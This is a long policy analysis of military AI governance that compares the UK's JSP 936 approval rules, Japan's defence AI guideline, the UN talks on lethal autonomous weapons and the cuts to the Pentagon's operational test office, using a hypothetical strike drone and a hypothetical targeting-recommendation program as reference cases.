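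JSP 936's public directive sets out who must approve each risk rating. It does not define what separates one rating from the next, such as how bad or how likely a harm must be to count as severe instead of major, because the ministry left the assessment method to Part 2. The directive also requires project owners to inform their organisation's responsible AI officer if a project is "medium or high risk", but neither term is among its five ratings.

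### How optimism lowers the approver's rank

JSP 936 states explicitly that the level of approval should depend on residual risk rather than inherent risk. The directive defines residual risk as the severity of a risk if the planned controls are in place and working as intended. Inherent risk is the danger before anyone applies controls.

That preference makes sense because almost any weapon could kill the wrong person if nothing restrained it. A scale based on inherent risk would therefore send nearly all of them to the second permanent secretary, who could give each one less attention. Designers would also gain nothing in the approval process by adding controls.

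But the definition assumes that the controls work, which is often in doubt. Suppose the target-recommendation program produces 200 recommendations a day and one in 50 would put civilians at risk, making four dangerous errors a day. The main control is the commander's review. A commander who catches nine in ten of these errors lets through an average of 0.4 a day. A tired commander who catches only one in four lets through three a day, more than seven times as many. An assessor who follows the definition would use the lower figure, which assumes the review works as intended.

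The lower estimate could bring the rating down from severe to major, or from major to moderate. The senior officials who might have questioned the estimate would then never see the project. An independent ethics assurance mechanism is recommended but not required for large projects and those with significant ethical risk, and its use depends partly on somebody already having recognised the risk.

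One remedy would be to choose the approver by inherent risk and let that person decide based on residual risk, but this would bring back some of the overload. A less burdensome rule would count a control as reducing risk only after testers had measured how well it works with real users. Until then, the rule would assume that the commander's review reduces risk only a little.

### Referral of weapons and contentious uses

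Existing ministry policy calls for special attention to AI used for kinetic effects, meaning physical force such as a missile strike, and to AI in novel or contentious applications. JSP 936 requires project teams to refer both kinds to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the ministry's policy team for AI, and to notify the Defence AI Centre.

The wording leaves the extent of this duty unclear. Teams must refer "special attention applications and any AI-enabled projects and programmes" where the ethical risk warrants ownership at the top of the department. If that condition applies to both groups, a weapon with a moderate rating needs no referral, and the special category adds almost nothing to what the table already requires. If it applies only to the other projects, the unit sees every AI weapon regardless of its rating and can challenge a rating that seems too low. The second reading better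 explains why the special category exists, but the first fits the sentence at least as well.

Even on the second reading, it is unclear whether the unit can refuse a project. It sets policy and advises, and the directive does not expressly give it that power.

### What a project has to demonstrate

Britain's testing rules are more specific than the Pentagon directive's, particularly for software that learns from data. The table groups the main safeguards by whether they are compulsory.

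| Subject | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for using AI | No compulsory item | For major risks and above, record why AI is preferable to existing technology |
| Test data | Keep training, test and verification data separate | Collect verification data separately where possible |
| Normal conditions | Demonstrate performance across the operational design domain, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases | Give evidence that the testing was sufficient |
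| Unexpected conditions | Demonstrate safe behaviour outside the domain | Include enemy action in the risk analysis |
| Updates | Test both existing and new behaviour | Ensure that staff understand any change in risk |
| Use | Monitor the surroundings and the AI's performance | Have an expert check outputs that support risky decisions |
| Advice to operators | Identify the system as AI-based | Identify other sources of information |

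For the drone, testing inside the domain might mean trials on military vehicles in open desert and where the desert meets a town. Testing outside the domain would include flying the drone over the town, where the best response might be not to fire. The requirement to test outside the domain is valuable because an enemy will try to lure the drone there.

Retesting old behaviour after an update can reveal catastrophic forgetting, in which a trained model loses an ability when it learns a new one. If a unit retrained the drone to recognise a new troop carrier, testers would also have to check that it could still recognise ambulances.

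The directive sets no error rate or number of trials. Teams must demonstrate performance with confidence that matches the risk of failure. Where AI replaces people, teams may be able to argue that it is no riskier than the people were. To make that argument for the target-recommendation program, the ministry would need to know how often its own staff mistake clinics for command posts.

JSP 936 also requires teams to consider how the AI will behave when it leaves its domain, including whether it should "fail safe" by stopping safely or "fail operational" by continuing its task, perhaps in a reduced form. An aircraft's flight controls need to keep working after a fault because stopping them would crash it. The choice is harder for a drone whose radio the enemy has jammed. Like the Pentagon's directive, JSP 936 does not require the drone to stop.

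Teams must limit the behaviour of a system that carries on operating, and may do so by restricting the area, time or functions available to it. An operational system found to be behaving outside acceptable bounds must be taken out of use until officials at the appropriate level have reviewed it. How easily that rule would apply depends on how the team set the bounds. If the approved target for the drone was no more than one wrong strike in 1,000, a single strike on a bus would not prove that the drone had exceeded its bounds, although the harm might be severe enough to justify a halt anyway.

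JSP 936 also allows "tailoring", which is close to a waiver. If an AI system cannot meet some of the requirements, the team must assess the added risk and manage it along with the others. The directive names no separate official to authorise tailoring and sets no end date for it. A more senior person would have to approve the project if the added risk raised its overall rating, so the check on tailoring depends on the rating being accurate. The assurance chapter has a firmer rule that the armed forces must not adopt an AI system if the difficulty of assuring it presents too much risk.

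The largest gap is that Part 1 does not require automatic logging, although teams must record where their data came from and senior leaders must keep evidence for their risk decisions. The American framework of 2024 did not require automatic logging either. Part 1 also has no incident-reporting procedure of its own. The ministry replaced references to internal policies with a placeholder in the public version, so unpublished rules may cover some of these gaps.

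### Rating the two reference systems

The vehicle-hunting drone is clearly AI in kinetic effects. A mistake could kill a busload of civilians, and no person approves the strike, so a critical or severe rating seems right, and the second permanent secretary would decide. The team could argue for a major rating by claiming that limits on area, an abort computer and thorough testing make such a mistake very unlikely. The public directive sets no minimum rating for a lethal weapon, so an even lower rating is possible in principle.

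The directive does not ban the drone either. According to the ministry's cover note, compliance depends on how a system works, not what it does. The ministry considers it much more likely than not that a team could eventually deliver any given concept responsibly. Shanahan's hierarchy, by contrast, has a top level of weapons that states should not use at all.

The target-recommendation program's rating depends on how far the assessor trusts the commander's check, as it does under the American safety standard. The rating could be moderate, which would let the Army itself approve the program, or as high as severe. It is also debatable whether the program counts as AI in kinetic effects, since it recommends strikes but does not carry them out.

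The "should" items matter most for the program. Identifying other sources of information would show how much the commander depends on the software, and an expert check would catch some of the clinics. Both steps would make the human review more than a formality, but a team short of time could skip them without breaching a compulsory requirement.

### An aiming point, one year on

The ministry did not expect immediate compliance. Its cover note describes JSP 936 as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Organisations that could not meet a requirement were to understand the risk and plan how to comply. For AI already in service, they should align with the policy as far as possible. The note gives no deadline, so it is hard to say when a missing safeguard becomes a breach.

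Each defence organisation has a responsible AI senior officer whose job is to close the gap. These officers make sure their organisation has suitable procedures, but they do not test or certify systems. Each organisation must also give the second permanent secretary an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first statements, from 17 organisations ranging from the Army to the police force that guards defence sites. It describes responsible AI as at a "formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority were not yet using AI. Most understood well where they used AI.

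The main difficulty in all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff. This shortage weakens the approval table as well as the testing. Someone who cannot examine an abort computer or a recognition model has little choice but to accept the developer's account of how well it works, and may therefore underestimate the residual risk.

The ministry also concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity. That may be true, but the report has no figures to check it against, such as the number of systems at each rating or how many projects officials refused, withdrew or tailored. The report also lists no recommendations, although its summary includes a call for the ministry to act on "the report's recommendations".

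Such counts would reveal little sensitive information. If the Army had rated 40 targeting tools and put every one at moderate or below, the figures would strongly suggest that assessors were underrating the risks, without revealing any secret capability. The American framework of 2024 set a precedent by requiring departments to publish the number of waivers they granted each year.

The campaign group Drone Wars UK, which opposes autonomous weapons, believes its *Killing By Code* contains the first published list of British programmes that bring AI into warfare. The ministry refused to give the group any details of three Royal Air Force programmes named Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) calls for mandatory testing and more transparency. JSP 936 already requires a good deal of testing, so transparency would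 probably add more than new testing requirements.

A freedom of information request in November 2026 showed that the ministry does not centrally record the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces, according to Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*. JSP 936 requires documents to state that AI helped to produce them, but it excludes common office tools where the risk is low, so the lack of central records is not necessarily a breach. It is also not evidence about targeting software. Without those records, however, the ministry could not easily find out whether staff were following the labelling rule.

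### The ethics panel

In 2021 the ministry also set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which ran for several years and had members from universities, industry and civil society. The panel helped develop the ministry's AI principles, commented on draft policies and reviewed some real cases. It was advisory, and projects could go ahead without consulting it.

A membership list from the Ministry of Defence (2024) names Paul Lincoln, then the second permanent secretary, as the panel's chair. The official who approved critical and severe risks therefore heard critics directly, which may have been the panel's greatest practical value. His role as chair also limited the panel's independence, because he ran the meetings of a group that might have criticised his decisions.

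The panel's secrecy was an early complaint. Drone Wars UK (2023) obtained papers showing that independent members had repeatedly asked for more openness while the Ministry of Defence withheld minutes and reports. The ministry later became more open and published *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025), from a meeting that December. The minutes list Richard Moyes of Article 36, which campaigns for limits on weapons, among the participants.

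The ministry has since replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group, according to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*. The campaigners saw the change as favouring technical expertise over ethics. Whether they are right depends on who sits on the new group and whether it examines particular weapons. A group with engineers who could challenge a developer's error rates might be more useful than the old panel, if it kept some members with no stake in selling AI to the ministry.

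### The Digital Targeting Web

The hardest test of the policy will probably be the Digital Targeting Web, a plan to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the British forces so that they can find and strike targets faster. The government announced it in May 2025 and pledged more than £1 billion. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, from the London defence research institute RUSI, reports that the government aimed to deliver a minimum version in 2026 and the Web itself in 2027.

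The Web will be a series of connected systems, according to Parliament's science office, POST. The Army's contribution is Project Asgard, which uses AI to link sensors with artillery and other weapons. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* says Asgard is meant to make the Army "ten times more lethal".

This structure is hard to assess under a policy that rates each use of AI separately. Suppose a strike depends on five tools that in turn detect an object, identify it, merge the reports, rank the target and match it to a weapon. If each tool is right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, all five will be right only about 90% of the time. Five teams could each justify a moderate rating for a tool that errs once in 50 uses, even though the whole chain errs about once in ten. JSP 936 requires teams to consider failures that spread between systems, but it does not name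 anyone to rate the whole chain. The ministry could fix this by treating each complete path from sensor to weapon as a single use of AI.

The Web's main purpose is speed, which affects how its managers think about safeguards. One of the project's principles is that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". The UK Defence Journal reported on a study, based on interviews with British officials and industry, that criticised this principle as a basic misunderstanding because technical and legal checks inherently slow things down.

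The principle is partly defensible. A commander can use a well-tested tool more quickly than a doubtful one, and clear rules can save developers from redoing work. The ministry makes a similar case for JSP 936 in its 2025 report. But some checks are useful because they delay a decision, and a manager who took the principle literally could discard them. RUSI recommends balancing assurance with operational pace by using methods that support secure software delivery in small steps. It also wants the ministry to address skills shortages in the organisations that assure the Web's software, a problem the responsible officers also identified.

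The Ministry of Defence's own guidance for the project is more cautious on security. The guiding principles for the Web in its *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) include adversarial testing and designs that keep working when units lose their connection.

Another initiative, Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Development), may put more direct pressure on the approval rules. It has £100 million to speed up military use of AI, and ministers have exempted it from some standard financial and procedural controls, Drone Wars UK reports in its article on the lessons of the Minab bombing. It is not clear whether the exemptions affect JSP 936. If they cover only purchasing rules, the ethical ratings still apply and matter more, because the ordinary spending checks would no longer slow a risky project.

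### Must a person choose the target?

In 2026 the British debate turned to whether people must always select targets. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the *Financial Times* in May that it should be possible to remove the human from the process when necessary, because Britain's adversaries would not accept the same limits. He said this was consistent with government policy, according to *Βρετανία* (2026), an account of the interview in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that officials were considering whether to lift requirements that humans always choose targets.

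Carns had a point about the policy. The ministry's 2022 statement calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in identifying, selecting and attacking targets, and JSP 936 treats such involvement as the way to achieve meaningful human control. Neither document's wording plainly requires a person to pick each target. A commander who gives the vehicle-hunting drone a search area, a time limit and a type of vehicle is involved in selecting targets, and the ministry could decide that this is enough in some circumstances. Britain's wording on human involvement is about as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment".

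The argument from adversaries is strongest where jamming cuts off the operator, since a force that insists on humans selecting targets may then be unable to strike at all. *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* (2025), an academic critique in The Conversation, had already answered a similar claim in the government's defence review. It accepted that competitors might ignore common ethical standards but denied that this could justify less responsible use by Britain. Jessica Dorsey, an international law scholar at Utrecht University, told the *Financial Times* that removing people from targeting decisions could considerably strain existing legal frameworks. Carns's argument also has a practical difficulty, because an enemy's disregard for limits makes an autonomous drone more desirable without improving its ability to tell a bus from a troop carrier.

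JSP 936 still provides one safeguard if ministers relax their approach. When a system has several levels of autonomy, the team must analyse its impact on people at every level. If a drone normally waited for an operator but could also choose its own targets, the ministry would have to assess both modes before approving it. An American programme office might try to avoid senior review by arguing that it did not intend to use the autonomous mode. That argument would not help a British team, although the team could still give the mode an optimistic rating.

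## Two-tier rules: Japan's defence research guidelines and the UN weapons talks

Japan has only two risk tiers and assigns them by what the equipment does, whereas an optimistic assessor can lower any of Britain's five ratings. The Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) classes a system as low risk if its AI's output does not affect any function with destructive capability. Every other system faces a review that can end the project.

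The guideline applies to machine-learning software in defence equipment, from the first concept to the end of research and development. It does not govern how troops later use the equipment, and it apparently would not cover a drone bought ready-made from abroad.

### How Japan reviews the high tier

| | Legal and policy review | Technical review | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | All those whose AI affects destructive functions | Those that pass the legal and policy review | Low-risk systems |
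| Timing | Before the project starts | Before the project starts, and before design approval, testing and operation | Progress meetings and similar occasions |
| Reviewers | A ministry meeting that includes legal experts and the offices responsible | Ministry staff who know AI, with outside experts consulted when necessary | The office running the project |
| Criteria | Lawfulness and human involvement | Seven technical requirements | The same seven requirements |
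| Result of failure | The ministry cancels the project | None stated | None stated |

The legal and policy review has two parts. Reviewers check that the planned weapon could be used lawfully, which includes distinguishing military targets from civilians and keeping civilian harm in proportion to the military gain. They also check that it is not a lethal autonomous weapon operating "completely without human involvement". The second check reflects Japanese policy, and the ministry may revise it as international talks develop.

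A system that passes is then labelled high risk, so the label covers only weapons the ministry is willing to develop. Those it refuses form a third, unnamed class, much like the top level of Shanahan's five-tier hierarchy.

The technical requirements cover human responsibility, operators' understanding, fairness, verifiability, reliability, safety and legal compliance. Reviewers ask, for instance, whether the design lets an operator intervene at the right time and whether testers have considered data that imitate real operations. They also ask whether someone could later verify the data and algorithms used to build the system. The guideline therefore covers records of development, but it does not require a log of what the system does in service. It also sets no error rates. For example, bias must stay within an "acceptable level" that the guideline does not define.

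The guideline specifies no consequence for failing the technical review. The review takes place just before design approval and testing, so the obvious consequence would be to withhold approval or stop the tests. But the guideline leaves the detailed procedures to separate rules, so a project with a poor result might also continue with a promise to improve.

### The two reference systems under the Japanese guideline

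The vehicle-hunting drone's software chooses what to destroy, so the legal and policy review applies. Whether the drone passes depends on what "completely without human involvement" means. The commander has some involvement, by setting the area, time and type of vehicle. But reviewers also consider whether the concept allows an appropriate level of human judgement to intervene, and nobody can intervene once the enemy jams the radio. The ministry would probably cancel the project or require an operator to approve each strike. The Pentagon's senior reviewers, by contrast, can approve a fully autonomous weapon.

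The target-recommendation program is harder to classify. Under the guideline, the risk tier depends on whether the AI affects destructive functions "within the system in which the equipment is included". If that system is a headquarters network with no weapons attached, the program is low risk, so the office developing it checks its own work and there is no legal review. If engineers connected the same program to artillery, its output would affect a destructive function and the project would need both reviews. The Pentagon's directive has a similar gap. Japan does at least apply the seven technical requirements, including measures against excessive reliance on the software, to low-risk projects.

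### Evidence of Japanese reviews

Neither the guideline nor the ministry's summary of it, *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), mentions a completed review. The summary lists an uncrewed combat-support vessel, AI for drones, a system of ground robots and a long-endurance underwater vehicle among the ministry's projects, but doesn't give their tiers. The vessel and the drone software, two of the most relevant cases, were already in development when the guideline appeared. The ministry promised only to consider "individual responses" for such projects, so these two may never have had the full set of reviews.

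The Japan Times raised two doubts about the reviews. Ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects, which makes objectivity hard to ensure, and they depend on companies to disclose AI data that the companies regard as intellectual property. Publishing the number of projects reviewed and cancelled would help with the first problem, as it would in Britain. The ministry would need to address the second in its contracts with the companies.

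### Prohibit some weapons, regulate the rest

Japan refuses to develop certain weapons and imposes heavier duties for others, which resembles the two-tier approach that governments have discussed in Geneva since 2014. Under that approach, states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate the rest. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

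A group of government experts spent 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 turning this idea into "elements of an instrument", and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The detailed drafting is visible in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft of December 2025. (GGE stands for the group of governmental experts, and LAWS for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

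The draft prohibits the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering or that cannot comply with the laws of war for some other reason. It also prohibits using a weapon whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. Other autonomous weapons belong to the regulated tier, where the draft has these measures:

| Subject | Measure | Strength |
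|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Review new weapons, and changes that significantly affect targeting | Should |
| Testing | Evaluate the weapon, including by realistic simulation of its use | Should |
| Limits | Restrict target types, duration, area and number of engagements; attack only military objects | Should |
| Learning in use | Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters | Should |
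| Stopping | Ensure timely deactivation, a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism, or both | Should |
| People | Train operators and commanders, provide understandable interfaces and counter automation bias | Should |
| Incidents | Maintain internal means of investigating and reporting possible violations of the laws of war | Must |
| Logging | No measure | None |

The vehicle-hunting drone could fit in the regulated tier. Its forty-minute limit and ten-kilometre square meet two of the draft's requirements, but the commander would also have to cap the number of strikes. A self-destruct mechanism that worked when the drone lost radio contact would meet the requirement for stopping it, because the draft allows self-destruction as an alternative to deactivation by an operator. Engineers could also retrain the drone weekly, with a new legal review whenever retraining significantly changed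 how it selects targets.

Using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war is already illegal, so the prohibited tier adds less than it might appear to. A dedicated rule could add a requirement that testers determine, before an attack, whether users can anticipate what the weapon will do in those circumstances. But the state that owns the weapon would make that judgement, and it could place the weapon in the regulated tier instead of the prohibited one.

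The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, proposes a clearer boundary. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and to restrict the others to objects that are military by nature. The drone could then attack tanks, but not a civilian lorry carrying enemy shells, which is a lawful target only because of how it is being used. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots would also ban weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026). A ban on certain targets is easier to apply than a ban on whatever is unlawful, though a user could still conceal what the software looks for.

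### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The September report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technical components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing death without intervention by an operator. Before the group adopted the report, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that whether a system meets this description depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The group had considered and rejected tests based on purpose, according to the United Nations transcript of that meeting.

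The definition used in the UN talks in Geneva is broader than the Pentagon's directive, under which an exemption can depend on intended use. It would cover a drone like Anduril's Altius regardless of what the drone's orders required.

The chair also distinguished weapons that choose among a category of targets, which are autonomous, from weapons sent against a particular formation that the attack's planners have identified, which apparently are not. The Pentagon draws much the same line and faces the same difficulty when a tank formation scatters before the weapon arrives.

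The target-recommendation program is not an autonomous weapon by itself, but it might become part of one. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated", while the adopted version requires only that they operate together. In a network where any sensor or program may pass a target to any weapon, a recommendation program that can feed an autonomous drone might count as a component of it. States would then arguably have to give the program a legal review. The chair, In den Bosch, said the new wording meant the same as the old, so a government that did not want to review its software could cite his statement.

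### The disputed measures

The sharpest dispute was over how well users must understand a weapon. The draft of July 2026 required LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the ICRC saw these requirements as part of implementing the ban on indiscriminate attacks. By 3 September the draft no longer gave explainability equal standing with the other three, as Chile complained in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The adopted report uses none of the four terms, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

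Opponents of the terms had a reasonable point, because engineers use them in different technical senses and no one can fully explain a large neural network. According to another United Nations transcript, one delegation proposed asking only that a weapon be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. That would have been better than deleting the terms, which also removed traceability, the nearest thing to a logging duty.

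The group also dropped a paragraph against states making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Cuba, Chile, New Zealand and the Philippines regretted its removal, although the Philippines accepted the chair's reasons. Human Rights Watch adds that the final text no longer refers to design and development. Japan's guideline covers those stages, which are also when a weapon is least expensive to change.

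The wording on human control also changed, from "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the December draft to "control and human judgment" in the final version. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States had objected in 2025 that the longer phrase was a new term with no basis in existing law, and that states understood it differently. The United States preferred to spell out legal duties and practical measures. For the drone, a specified time limit would probably be a stronger safeguard than either phrase.

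Even the meaning of "must" is contested. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the word only restates duties a country already has, and that human control does not mean constant direct control. A government that shares this view could accept the whole report without changing anything it does.

### What the review conference decided

The convention's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with the report, and finished on 21 November 2026. They gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument remained possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

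The mandate advances the work from listing elements to drafting an instrument. But states must still agree by consensus, so any of the 128 parties could block a binding protocol in 2028. Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion without a clear aim would settle none of the open issues.

### Where governments stand

Russia is the firmest opponent of new law. At the September preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, it said that existing law applies fully, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It also argued autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. That could happen if they were more accurate than the weapons they replaced, but a government would need good evidence of their reliability to know whether they were.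 Russia led the resistance in November and stalled from the first day, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian account of reporting by *The Guardian*.

The United States also opposes new binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough, Reuters reported in March 2026 in a story carried by ThePrint. Human Rights Watch lists the United States and Russia among the states that weakened the September report. But diplomats told *The Guardian* that the American delegates in November had looked for a way to reach consensus, while the Russians had not acted in good faith.

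China welcomed the September report and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. In November, *The Guardian* listed China among the states supporting or open to a new protocol. China had said during the drafting that the text left some of its concerns unanswered, so its openness may depend on what a protocol would contain.

India called the draft "very promising" but wanted more work on the risk-reduction measures and on the risk that weapons could be diverted to unauthorised users. It asked for verbs that would not prejudge the instrument's legal nature. India neither endorsed nor rejected a treaty in that statement.

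Britain praised the report and wants the work to stay within the convention. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Türkiye, South Korea and Japan among the states that opposed a binding law in November and preferred a non-binding agreement. The same article describes European and NATO states as open to a new protocol, which is hard to reconcile with that list, though some governments may accept a protocol only if its duties are weak. Japan is on the list even though its guideline says that states should not be permitted to develop or use lethal weapons that operate without any human involvement.

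Around 100 countries want binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations. In October, 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument, but the vote did not settle whether it should be binding. Austria argues for a treaty on the grounds that separate national approaches and interpretations could undermine the law. The national rules partly support this argument, since Japan would probably refuse a drone that the Pentagon could approve.

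Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. No single government could then veto it, but it would bind only those that joined, and Russia and the United States probably would not. The main producers may ignore strong rules, so supporters have to decide whether to settle for weaker ones that those producers might accept.

### The non-binding declarations

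Governments have found it easier to agree on promises without legal force. The main one is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Fifty-eight states had endorsed it by December 2024, according to Japan's guideline, which reproduces the declaration's ten measures. A separate initiative led by the Netherlands and South Korea, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), produced another document affirming that armed forces should use AI responsibly and lawfully.

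The 2023 declaration covers military AI in general, so it applies to the target-recommendation program as well as the drone. Under its rudimentary form of tiering, states should have senior officials oversee "high-consequence applications". For all military AI, it calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life, documentation that defence staff can audit, training that reduces automation bias, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. For software that keeps learning, states should check that critical safety features have not deteriorated.

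The declaration's measures are broader than those in the Geneva text, and more governments with advanced weapons can accept them because they are not legally binding. They may still be useful inside a ministry. Japan drew on the declaration when it wrote its guideline, and a project can be stopped under that guideline.

### Checking compliance and the cost of breaking the rules

The strongest sanction in either scheme is Japan's power to cancel a project that fails the legal and policy review. It applies before the project starts, when the ministry has spent little money and no company has a finished product to defend. Once a prototype exists, cancelling is more expensive, and the guideline no longer requires cancellation after a failure. No outside body checks the ministry's decisions, and the guideline does not require the ministry to report them to parliament or the public.

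The December 2025 draft from Geneva does not provide for inspections or penalties, or require states to report to each other. It encourages governments to share their legal review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. It also requires them to suppress violations of the laws of war by people under their jurisdiction and to investigate incidents through internal mechanisms. Inspection would be hard in any case because, as Panwar pointed out, autonomy is usually implemented in software.

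Suppose the drone strikes a bus. Under the draft, the state that launched it would investigate, using whatever records it had chosen to keep, and could withhold the findings. If it concluded that the drone had worked as intended and the strike was lawful, the draft would give other states no procedure for challenging that conclusion. They could still accuse the state of breaking the existing laws of war.

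## The Pentagon's test office after the 2025 cuts

In 1983 Congress created an office inside the Pentagon to oversee realistic tests of weapons and report the results to lawmakers. This arrangement is more independent than Japan's, where the defence ministry reviews its own weapons projects. Both the office and its head, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, are called DOT&E. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, less than six months after it had issued detailed rules for testing AI.

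### Who tests a weapon

The company and the programme office first test whether the system meets its specifications and correct the faults they find. The armed service's own test agency then has troops use it in conditions that resemble combat. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the watchdog group POGO, explains that these operational tests assess whether a weapon will be useful in a fight, which meeting a specification does not guarantee.

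The services run most of these tests themselves, and a service that has spent years and billions of dollars on a weapon has a reason to interpret ambiguous results generously. For programmes on its oversight list, DOT&E approves the test plans, judges whether the testing was adequate, and sends its evaluation to the defense secretary and Congress. The list covers programmes that are very expensive, attract high-level interest or provide a critical combat capability. Congress created the office after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests, according to a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

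### What the test manual requires of AI

The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which supplements the general policy on operational testing in *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). The manual covers AI-enabled systems as well as autonomous ones, so it can apply to the target-recommendation program, which the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes.

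Its most useful rule is that testers keep one set of data hidden from developers. Developers train a model on one set, tune it on a second and share a third with the testers. The testers' own set must have nothing in common with those three, and it must include unfamiliar conditions and allow for faulty inputs. If developers could see it, they could train the drone to pass the test without making it any better at recognising vehicles elsewhere.

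Testers must also evaluate the model inside the complete system, with the people who use it. They look at how often the system does something unintended, whether users can predict its behaviour, and whether users notice a problem in time to prevent harm. For the target-recommendation program, testers could mix 50 clinics into several thousand recommendations and count how many of the clinics commanders approve as targets. This would measure how reliably commanders catch errors, which an assessor would otherwise have to guess. When testers stage realistic attacks on the system, they must include attempts to deceive the model and to corrupt its data.

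Test plans must state when and how often developers retrain the model, and which tests they must then repeat. After fielding, the test organisations must support monitoring, "such as" automatic alerts, automatic disengagement and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. This comes close to requiring a fallback mode, but these are only examples, so the wording does not require every system to have one.

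The manual does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, because test procedures for them are immature. A target-recommendation program built on a commercial language model would probably be outside its scope, even though Hegseth's January 2026 strategy aims to give the armed forces such models within 30 days of release. The manual also sets no minimum number of trials, leaving test organisations to define what is adequate. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and its companion guidebook on autonomous systems (2025) provide separate guidance for developmental tests.

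A programme on DOT&E's oversight list needs the office's approval for any departure from the manual. How strictly the AI rules apply therefore depends partly on how many programmes are on the list and whether the office has enough staff to review their requests.

### The order of May 2025

Hegseth's order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cited an internal review that had found functions that were redundant or not required by statute. Hegseth wrote that these functions hindered the rapid delivery of weapons. The order limited the office to 30 civilian positions, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. It ended contractor support within seven days and forecast savings of more than $300 million a year. The office still had to meet its legal duties.

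Sources differ on how many people worked at the office before the cuts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports 126 civilian positions, of which 106 were filled. It draws on a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), but a table in that audit adds up to only 89 positions, perhaps because it omits units that the order abolished. In Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), a defence official put the number at the time at 94 staff, including military personnel. On the audit's figures, the order removed between two-thirds and three-quarters of the civilian positions. Some later returned, and GAO reported that the office had 45 by January 2026.

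The auditors concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. The remaining staff took on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields. Ending the support contract also interrupted their access to test data for about two months. The gaps in expertise included electronic warfare, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Testers need that expertise to judge how a drone behaves when an enemy jams it. The office also lost its directorate for emerging technologies and its executive-level deputy directors, whose rank had put them on roughly equal terms with two-star generals.

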